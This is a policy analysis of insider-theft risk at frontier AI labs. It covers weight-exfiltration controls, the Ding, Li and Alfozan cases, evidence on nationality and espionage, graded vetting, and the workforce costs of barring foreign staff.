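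Data-monitoring tools record or block transfers to personal accounts, USB drives and outside servers. They work well for weights because the files are large. If a set of weights takes up two terabytes and a thief can move only ten gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, the theft takes 200 days. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic and two-person approval for access to weights in May 2025. Traffic limits do little to protect ideas, since a document explaining a secret training method may be smaller than a photograph.

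Under departure controls, a lab closes the accounts of employees who are about to leave, recovers their devices and reviews what they downloaded in their last weeks. The review can catch someone who copied files to take to a new job, but only after the copying, because employees know they are leaving before the employer does. The lab therefore has to keep several months of logs.

If nobody follows up on alerts, monitoring only records the loss. Investigators have to find out whether an unusual download was theft or an engineer backing up a project, preserve the evidence and, if necessary, call the FBI. They can also stop a theft in progress.

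### Ding, Li and Alfozan

Three recent cases at AI companies show how these controls perform. Only Linwei Ding has been convicted. Xuechen Li's former employer accused him in a civil complaint, and prosecutors have accused Abdulrahman Alfozan.

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI | Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Jury convicted him in January 2026 | xAI sued him in August 2025 | Charged in October 2026, pleaded not guilty |
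| Immigration status | Chinese national, with US status unclear | Unclear | Saudi national, reportedly with a green card |
| What he took or attempted | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Confidential files on xAI's technology (alleged) | Secret recording of executives' meetings (alleged) |
| How the company found out | Investigation of a later upload, then old logs | Review of logs after he resigned | Staff found a device behind a television |
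| Would a foreign-person bar have applied? | Only if he had no green card or similar status | Only if he had no green card or similar status | No, if the press report is right |

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This hid the transfers from Google's monitoring for about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

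Google began to investigate after another upload in December 2023. Ding told the company he had kept nothing, but later that month Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It searched his older activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads. The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

The Justice Department's announcements identify Ding as a Chinese national living in California, which does not establish whether he was a "foreign person". If he was on a work visa, a strict bar would have kept him away from the files. The rules in force might not have, because BIS's October 2022 exemption for sharing advanced computing technology inside the United States could well have covered part of what he took. Comparing his badge records with his travel, or flagging large numbers of uploads to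 one personal account, could have exposed him regardless of his nationality.

xAI's case against Li concerns an American competitor. The company alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal device three days before resigning in July 2025. It says it discovered the copying in a review of its logs two weeks after he left, and that Li then admitted taking files. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Nothing in these accusations depends on Li's citizenship. An American engineer moving to a competitor would have the same motive and the same chance to copy files in the last week, and the departure review that exposed the copying would have worked on either.

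The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Alfozan. On or about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it.

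Other alleged evidence came from searches of digital records. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Alfozan of using a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous audio recorder. On October 5, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television, and security staff found a similar recorder in his unattended bag.

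Prosecutors have presented circumstantial evidence of a Saudi connection but have not charged the arrested OpenAI employee with espionage. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court filing in which prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. They also say he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for a flight three days after his arrest. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

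The espionage theory has since weakened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes a defence motion in which Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. On November 24 the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Before the ruling, prosecutors had objected that the defence was wrongly treating their investigation as complete. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that his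 trial on the single charge, secretly recording private conversations, will start on January 20, 2027.

The Justice Department's announcement calls Alfozan a "national of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia", but the Washington Post article by Dwoskin and colleagues reports that he had a green card, which would exempt him from any rule about foreign persons. A locked door would have obstructed him more directly than a nationality rule. OpenAI now keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises.

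### What the prosecution figures can support

Supporters of a nationality test can point to a pattern in American prosecutions. The Justice Department has said that about 80 per cent of its economic-espionage cases alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets for a foreign government, so it involves a state by definition. Ordinary trade-secret theft can benefit anyone, including a local competitor.

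Those percentages describe who would benefit from the theft, not the defendant's citizenship. In 2014 a jury in San Francisco convicted Walter Liew, a naturalised American, and Robert Maegerle, a retired DuPont engineer, over the sale to a Chinese state-owned company of DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. Both count towards the share of cases linked to China, but a bar on foreign persons would not have stopped either man.

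In a 2018 study of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim used defendants' names to estimate their ancestry. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants between 1997 and 2009 and 52 per cent between 2009 and 2015. Chinese theft may have grown, but prosecutors may also have looked harder for it. Kim found that about one in five Asian defendants was never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. This suggests that Asian suspects were charged on less evidence. If so, the 52 per cent figure overstates the share of thefts committed by people with Chinese names.

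The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is an even less reliable sample. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that 130 of the 148 people (88 per cent) charged in the initiative's 77 cases were of Chinese heritage. But prosecutors had chosen the cases for a connection to China. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and many concerned grant applications or visas.

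A better comparison adjusts for the size of each group. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. About 60 per cent were born abroad. He put the annual chance that a foreign-born resident would spy and be identified at 1 in 2.2 million, about six times the rate of 1 in 13.1 million for someone born in the United States. This is rather strong evidence that birthplace has some value in predicting spying, because it comes from an organisation that generally opposes restrictions on immigrants.

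Nowrasteh's count is weaker evidence for the legal distinction between foreign persons and everyone else, because its foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders, whom the export rules treat like other Americans. The count also combines spying on the government with spying on companies, and it covers only identified spies, who are an unknown fraction of all spies. No published study seems to compare theft rates between AI lab staff on visas and other staff, which is the comparison a lab would need.

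Headline cases at AI labs can't establish whether nationality predicts theft. Just Security cites research finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Even if origin had no effect on who steals, three thieves picked at random from that group would all be foreign-born or foreign-educated about a third of the time.

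### Chinese law and pressure on relatives

Statistics about past thieves may miss part of the concern about China. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support and cooperate with the country's intelligence work. An engineer in San Francisco can ignore that duty, but might not be able to ignore a call from parents in Chengdu whom the security police have just visited. Vetting for greed or dishonesty would not identify this risk, because the engineer may have an excellent record and no wish to steal anything.

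Chinese officials do use relatives to put pressure on people abroad. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government brought an 82-year-old man from China to New Jersey to press his son to go home and face corruption charges. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign, including Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant whom President Trump later pardoned. The target was a fugitive official, not an AI researcher, but the same method could be used on anyone with family in China.

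That is also the main objection to using US immigration status as the test. The Chengdu parents are equally exposed to pressure from China whether their daughter is on a work visa, has a green card or has become an American citizen. A foreign-person bar would exclude her only while she is on the visa. It would also exclude her colleagues from Toronto and Munich, whose governments have no comparable record of threatening relatives. A bar limited to Chinese citizens would not exclude those colleagues, but it would still stop applying to her once she became an American citizen.

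McMahon's part in the New Jersey campaign also shows that a foreign government can hire a citizen. The same happened at Twitter. US prosecutors charged two former employees in 2019 with collecting information on users for Saudi Arabia. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had left the country before they could arrest him. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. A rule against foreign staff might have kept Alzabarah out of Twitter's systems, but it would not have applied to Abouammo.

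The risk of coercion is a good reason to ask some employees about their family and contacts, but not to sort the whole workforce by visa. A lab can also reduce the risk by giving staff someone to report threats to. An employee who reports a threat can get help and temporarily give up sensitive access. But a frightened employee would be sensible to keep quiet if reporting meant losing their job.

### A base-rate illustration

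How much theft a bar would prevent depends on the two groups' relative risk and size. All the figures in this example are invented except the highest relative risk, which matches Nowrasteh's comparison of foreign-born and native-born people.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees who all stay for ten years. There are 3,500 US persons (citizens, green-card holders and protected refugees) and 1,500 foreign persons. Each US person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a serious theft in that time, so the lab should expect 3.5 of them to try. The table shows what happens if the lab bars all 1,500 foreign persons.

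| Risk for a foreign person, compared with a US person | Expected foreign thieves | Share of all thieves the bar excludes | Honest people excluded for each thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.5 | 30 per cent | 999 |
| Twice as high | 3 | 46 per cent | 499 |
| Six times as high | 9 | 72 per cent | About 166 |

Supporters of a bar can fairly point to the last row. If foreign persons were six times as likely to steal, excluding them would remove most of the thieves, and a lab guarding something dangerous enough might accept the loss of its honest foreign staff. But 99.4 per cent of the people it excluded would never have stolen anything, and it would still have 3.5 thieves among its remaining employees and be no better protected against them.

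The 72 per cent figure is also too optimistic, because it holds only if a foreign government gives up when its own citizens can't get in. An intelligence service that wanted the weights would try to recruit a US citizen or green-card holder, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. That would take time and some approaches might fail, so the restriction would have some effect, but less than the table implies.

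Controls on access compare well with a nationality bar. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 employees can reach the weights, and two-person approval and monitoring together stop 80 per cent of attempts to copy them, whatever the thief's nationality and without excluding anyone. The 80 per cent is a guess, like the other figures, but even controls half as effective would stop some thefts of the weights by citizens, while a nationality bar would stop none.

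A lab could use both, but once it has strong access controls, a bar prevents only the thefts by foreign persons that those controls would have missed. In the example, with a sixfold risk, controls that covered everything worth stealing and stopped 80 per cent of attempts would leave 2.5 successful thefts out of 12.5 attempts. Adding the bar would prevent 1.8 of those 2.5, and the lab would still lose 1,500 employees. It would therefore lose more than 800 employees for each theft prevented, compared with 167 when it had no other controls.

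### Vetting people according to their access

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel propose in Just Security that labs scale vetting to the harm an employee's access could cause. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological and cyber abilities would also undergo a review of "substantive contacts", the test of travel, business and personal ties that some export rules already use for employees abroad. The few who can move raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

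For that last group, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting SEAD-4, a directive with 13 guidelines that federal agencies use to decide who may hold a security clearance. The guidelines include foreign influence, foreign preference, money problems, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. An official weighs them together. For example, a large gambling debt counts against an applicant, but a repayment plan kept for three years counts in their favour. The lab would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, which repeats the record checks while the person holds the job.

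With rare exceptions, the US government gives clearances only to US citizens. It still asks them about relatives abroad and applies guidelines on foreign influence, because it does not regard citizenship as sufficient proof of loyalty. A lab that used these guidelines would examine a naturalised engineer with parents in Chengdu and another US citizen who had received large undisclosed payments from Riyadh. It could clear a Canadian on a visa who had no such ties.

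Graded vetting would have had mixed results in the three cases. Regular declarations of outside work would have forced Ding to disclose the Chinese start-ups or lie, and a false declaration is easier to prove than a motive. A review of foreign contacts would not have warned xAI of an engineer's move to OpenAI. Such a review would probably have noted Alfozan's Saudi ties, since he worked part-time for a venture-capital fund that promotes technology in the Middle East, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. But a mid-level engineer might not have been given that review, and his alleged target was a conversation between executives. A lab that sets vetting levels by computer access alone would miss that kind of risk, so it should also consider access to rooms and people.

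A contacts review can also become a nationality test in effect. Nearly all Chinese-born staff have relatives in China whom they call and visit, while most Americans have nothing comparable to declare. If reviewers treat every such contact as disqualifying, they will exclude mostly the same people as a ban on Chinese staff would, along with many naturalised citizens. To avoid this, a lab has to ask what each contact could make the employee do. A brother who teaches at a village school presents a different risk from one who works for a military research institute, although someone could pressure the employee by threatening either.

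### California's disclosure law and federal help with vetting

California law makes confidential vetting harder at most of the large labs. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes him as saying that an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

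A spy who read the report would learn what the investigators had noticed and perhaps who had talked to them. But an innocent engineer whom the firm has confused with someone of the same name needs to read it to correct the mistake. The risk of confusing people this way is high with Chinese names, because different people's names often have the same spelling in Latin letters.

The law requires a lab to get a person's permission before ordering a report for routine vetting, but not when it orders the report because it suspects that person of wrongdoing, for example after finding a recorder behind a television. A lab can also have its own employees do more of the checks, since the law's main duties apply to reports from outside agencies. California, however, gives people a right to copies of many public records that an employer collects about them.

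According to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence agencies to look for threats among its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but they lose access to classified files when they leave government. A lab's team can find an undeclared company in a Chinese business register, but it can't see an intercepted message that names one of the lab's engineers.

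National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) could give labs some access to that knowledge. Issued a week before the June order against Anthropic, it directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models. Their help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. They also want Congress to override ICRAA and similar state laws, but only for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

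Under that arrangement, an engineer could lose a job because of a file that neither the engineer nor the employer has read. The clearance system partly addresses this by generally giving people who are turned down written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and a chance to appeal. A vetting service for labs would need similar protections, as well as a rule on whether a lab may ignore a recommendation. If the same agencies can send the lab an export-control letter, few executives will feel free to overrule them.

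Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security on November 30, that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national-security responsibility instead of leaving it to each company as a business decision. There is a good economic argument for this. A lab that loses its weights to a hostile state bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to spend less on preventing theft than would be best for the country as a whole.

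Federal responsibility would also give officials more influence over whom the labs employ. According to Just Security, The Information reported that before the June executive order, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the order. Labs would therefore have strong reason to get the criteria in writing before accepting government vetting, including whether an agency may recommend against someone because of citizenship alone.

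## What the controls cost the research workforce

A lab that excluded people for citizenship alone would lose part of its research staff, but nobody outside the labs knows how much. The published studies record where researchers were born or went to university, but hardly ever their immigration status, which the export rules depend on.

### How many researchers come from abroad

The most quoted figure is that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which combined three lists of 100 researchers at US institutions: those with the most AI papers, the most citations and the highest h-index (a score that rewards many well-cited papers) between 2010 and 2021. With overlaps removed, the lists contained 217 people. CSET searched their CVs and public profiles for signs of a birthplace, school or degree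 abroad, and traced 50 to China, 14 to India, ten to the United Kingdom and nine to Taiwan.

"Foreign-educated" is broad enough to include an American with a doctorate from Oxford, though CSET left out anyone whose background was unclear. Just Security dates the figure to July 2023, but CSET last checked the 217 researchers' careers in September 2022. Most of them were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 per cent held university positions while publishing, so they are a poor guide to the engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic today.

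*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, sampled more broadly, covering researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treated the country of a person's undergraduate degree as their origin. It found that people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 per cent of these researchers at US institutions in 2022. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* splits this into 37 per cent American and 38 per cent Chinese. The 2019 breakdown below comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment.

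| Researchers at US institutions | From abroad | From China |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's 217 leading researchers, 2010 to 2021 | 70 per cent, by birth or education | 23 per cent |
| NeurIPS authors, 2019 | 69 per cent, by first degree | 27 per cent |
| NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 63 per cent, by first degree | 38 per cent |

The country where a researcher earned their first degree is only a rough stand-in for nationality. A Chinese citizen who came to Berkeley at 18 counts as American, and an American who studied at McGill counts as Canadian. Still, both methods suggest that roughly two thirds of prominent AI researchers in the United States came from or studied in another country.

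Just Security repeats two of the newer figures from a website presented as version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*: 38 per cent of researchers at leading conferences took their first degree in China, and 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. Neither figure is safe to use. The site puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 at 16 per cent, but Sheehan and Zhuang, working from the original data, put it at 37 per cent. The site also describes 38 per cent as a rise from 29 per cent five years earlier, although MacroPolo measured 47 per cent in 2022. It lists about 9,100 accepted papers but only 4,622 authors, which is hard to believe in a field where most papers have several authors. The 2022 figures are therefore the newest sound ones for the whole workforce.

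### From foreign-born to foreign person

A rule about foreign persons would affect far fewer people than these shares suggest. About half of all immigrants in the United States are citizens, and roughly another quarter hold green cards. AI researchers generally arrived more recently, so more of them are probably still on visas. But CSET cites a finding that about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once eligible.

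How long foreign staff wait for a green card depends on where they were born. US law generally limits people born in any one country to about 7 per cent of employment-based green cards each year. In some categories, an Indian engineer can wait more than a decade, while a French colleague in the same job waits a year or two. A bar on all foreign persons would therefore last longest for Indian and Chinese staff, even if the rule itself treated every nationality alike.

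The press confused birthplace with immigration status during the June order. The IBTimes UK headline *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* implies that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, lost access because he was not American. The article explains that Karpathy has a green card and was exempt. It reports the same of Chris Olah, a co-founder born abroad, but lists the philosopher Amanda Askell among those affected. Anthropic would not confirm any individual's details.

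No lab has published the share of its staff who are foreign persons. Unsourced guesses about Anthropic posted online range from 30 to 70 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the company gave no staff count when it warned of visa trouble in its October securities filing.

The closest official figure is for H-1B visas, the main work visa for specialists. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. Some may have left or received green cards since. The count also omits staff on other visas, such as Canadians admitted under the North American trade agreement, people with "extraordinary ability" visas and recent graduates working on student visas. It shows that Anthropic has hundreds of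 staff on visas, but it can't be used to calculate their share of the workforce.

### What suspicion did after 2018

The best evidence on how researchers react to official suspicion comes from studies of the Justice Department's China Initiative. These studies are only indirect evidence of what a nationality-based bar at an AI lab would do, because they cover mostly university scientists, few of whom worked on AI, and because the initiative prosecuted people rather than barring them from anything.

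*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, reports the best-known survey, which 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities answered between December 2021 and March 2022. 72 per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents said they wished to contribute to American leadership in science.

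The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, ran the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. The survey was also done only once, so it can't show how much fear there was before 2018. Scientists who think about leaving may not leave. But the answer about grants matters even if nobody emigrates, because a scientist who stays and avoids federal money may drop the projects that need it.

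Xie and colleagues also tracked departures using the addresses on scientific papers. They counted a move when, for example, a Chinese-origin author who had published from Ohio began publishing from Beijing. By this measure, annual departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, with a sharp increase after 2018. The timing fits the China Initiative, but also the pandemic, better-paid jobs in China and a growing number of Chinese scientists in America who could leave.

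Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). They compared changes among ethnically Chinese students and scientists with changes among others over the same years, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by an estimated 2 to 6 per cent.

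This is stronger evidence than the survey because it has a comparison group and ends before the pandemic. It still can't separate the effect of the prosecutions from the effects of visa delays and general hostility, which reached the same people in the same years. A fall of 2 to 6 per cent is small for one scientist, but across 1,000 researchers who had not been accused of anything, it would equal the work of 20 to 60 people.

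### Who stayed and who stopped coming

Most AI researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

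That is close to the old norm. The New York Times cites a CSET study in which nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. If 2018 to 2025 had set off an exodus of top AI researchers, it should have appeared among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100. (CSET's *Voices of Innovation* also gives a stay rate of 87 per cent, but for leading researchers from all foreign countries in 2022.)

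The sample is small. Allowing only for random variation, the true rate for similar researchers could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. The sample also consists of people who had done well in America and had the most to give up. Many must have had green cards by 2025, so foreign-person rules would not have applied to them. The count predates the June order, and no comparable count covers 2026.

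A retention rate weights every researcher equally, which can mislead when a few matter far more than the rest. Of the ten who left, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in 2023.

The evidence on new arrivals is worse for the United States. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the NeurIPS researchers in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers now stay at home. American suspicion is probably only part of the reason, because MacroPolo found the same tendency in India, and no American programme had singled out Indians. Nearly all top Indian researchers had gone abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed in 2022. Better jobs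 at home can explain the trend in both countries.

China also depends less on American training than it once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. If the United States turned Chinese researchers away, it would therefore lose people it could have employed, while China could still train its own.

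Counting people also leaves out what they know. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a Singapore-based analyst, who expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. Li says, "What stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. The United States would lose some of that knowledge too, since Chinese laboratories now publish methods worth learning from.

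### Two weeks at Anthropic

The June order is the only known case of a government barring a lab's foreign staff from its newest models. The bar lasted ten working days for Mythos 5 and slightly longer for Fable 5.

There is no public record of how much work Anthropic lost in that time. The company has not said how many employees lost access, which projects slipped or whether anyone resigned. Employees could still use older, less capable Claude models. If 1,000 employees lost access and each got 20 per cent less done, the company would have lost 2,000 working days over ten days, or nearly nine person-years. Both inputs are invented, but they suggest that a company of Anthropic's size could absorb a short lockout, though the loss would be significant. A permanent bar with the same effect would deprive it of the work of 200 full-time staff every year.

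The order would have caused similar trouble for customers if Anthropic had been able to apply it selectively. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams" and lead people to workarounds that are harder to see. Security teams often include people of several nationalities, and a team that can't share a tool may well stop using it.

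The longer-term risk is to recruitment. A researcher choosing between jobs in San Francisco and London in July 2026 had just learned that they could lose their main work tool in one evening because of a letter. No published data yet show whether candidates turned down American labs for that reason.

Other immigration measures would make any such effect hard to isolate. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in June 2026. The government appealed, and in late October court orders were still blocking it from collecting the fee. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265.

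Anthropic told investors in October that limits on the flow of technical talent could hurt its ability to recruit and keep staff. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence of actual harm. Rahman quotes a more unusual warning from the same filing, that the company's public positions on AI policy could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". A government can more easily put pressure on an employer whose foreign staff need its permission to work, whatever the permission was originally for.

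### Proposals to exclude foreigners and to keep them

Before the June executive order, officials considered a general bar on foreign lab staff. Nobody has published the text, so it is unclear whether the bar would have exempted green-card holders or covered all models.

In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton, Mike Lee, James Risch and Jim Justice, made a narrower demand in public. They asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from the 17 national laboratories, where the department runs its Genesis Mission to speed up AI development. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), the senators cited China's intelligence law and Beijing's intimidation of people abroad. They also argued that the department can't properly vet so many applicants, especially as China increasingly conceals their ties to the Communist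 Party, and concluded that only a complete ban would be reliable.

The article cites about 3,200 Chinese nationals whom the department cleared to work at the laboratories in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. A House investigation counted about 2,000 Chinese citizens working there by 2025, and more than 4,000 papers written jointly with Chinese institutions. These numbers support the point about workload, since 3,200 thorough investigations a year would strain any security office. They are weak evidence of harm, because joint papers are public by design and the article cites no count of thefts. If the department has too many people to vet, another option would be to vet only those who do sensitive work.

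Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Faster citizenship would spare labs much of the export-control work and let them keep people who might otherwise give up during a ten-year wait.

Mulligan's proposal would do nothing about spying itself, so it needs some form of vetting as well. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in hiring from the largest possible pool. Current policy runs counter to the proposal. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that is a key step towards many employment-based green cards.

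Critics of exclusion argue that the United States gains more from foreign researchers than its rivals do. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, describes an exceptional "capture effect" in which the United States attracts and keeps high performers educated in China. Just Security warns that a broad ban could push these researchers towards foreign competitors, and notes that Beijing already recruits abroad through programmes such as Qiming.

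The case of Qian Xuesen shows how badly exclusion can go. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, during the anti-communist investigations, the US government revoked his security clearance. It then held him in the country for five years before letting him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. Qian was too exceptional to be evidence about the average visa holder, but a policy that drives out thousands of people can do serious damage even if only one or two of them are like him.

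### When the loss might be worth bearing

Supporters of a bar can accept nearly all of this and still think the bar is worthwhile. Losing researchers slows a lab gradually, while a single theft of model weights could give a rival the work of thousands of people overnight.

The example lab from the discussion of insider risk has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are foreign persons, and access controls that already stop 80 per cent of thefts. If each excluded person would have done $1 million a year of work that a replacement would not supply, barring all 1,500 would cost the lab $15 billion over ten years.

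| Theft risk for a foreign person, compared with a US person | Further thefts prevented in ten years | Cost per theft prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.3 | $50 billion |
| Twice as high | 0.6 | $25 billion |
| Six times as high | 1.8 | About $8 billion |

A price of $8 billion could be reasonable. Anthropic alone took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rahman, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm many others besides the company. A price of $50 billion is much harder to justify, particularly if Chinese models would catch up within about seven months anyway. The answer depends on the relative risk, which nobody has measured for lab staff, and on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service wouldn't recruit an American instead.

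Progress in AI could strengthen or weaken the case for a nationality bar. If models do more of the research, the case could get stronger, because a lab may need fewer people and stolen weights would contain more of the lab's ability to make progress, which makes them more valuable. But each remaining researcher may also matter more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371 per cent in a year, so losing one person could hurt a lab far more than it used to.

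### A total bar, a country bar and graded access

This comparison of the main options uses the same invented lab. It assumes that 400 of the 1,500 foreign persons are Chinese citizens, and that people barred from the newest models stay but get half as much done. Under graded access, the lab instead reviews the 500 employees of any nationality who handle weights or test dangerous abilities. Each review takes 20 hours, and the lab moves 24 people to less sensitive work, where they also get half as much done.

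| | Bar on all foreign persons | Bar on Chinese citizens without green cards | Graded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People restricted | 1,500 | 400 | 24 |
| Work lost per year, in full-time jobs | 750 | 200 | 12, plus about 6 for the reviews |
| Whom it misses | Disloyal or coerced US persons | The same, and recruits from every other country | People who successfully hide their contacts, and anyone outside the 500 jobs |

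The lab would lose less work under graded access than under the country bar even if these guesses are badly wrong. If reviewers were ten times as strict and restricted 240 people, the lab would lose the equivalent of about 126 jobs, compared with 200 under the country bar.

Most of the extra harm a total bar does to the workforce comes from excluding people whose governments are not the main worry. Of the roughly 152 foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in CSET's sample, about 100 came from outside China, including from Britain, India and Taiwan. A government worried about Chinese espionage would gain little by excluding a British engineer, unless the engineer was a spy using a false passport or a Briton recruited by China.

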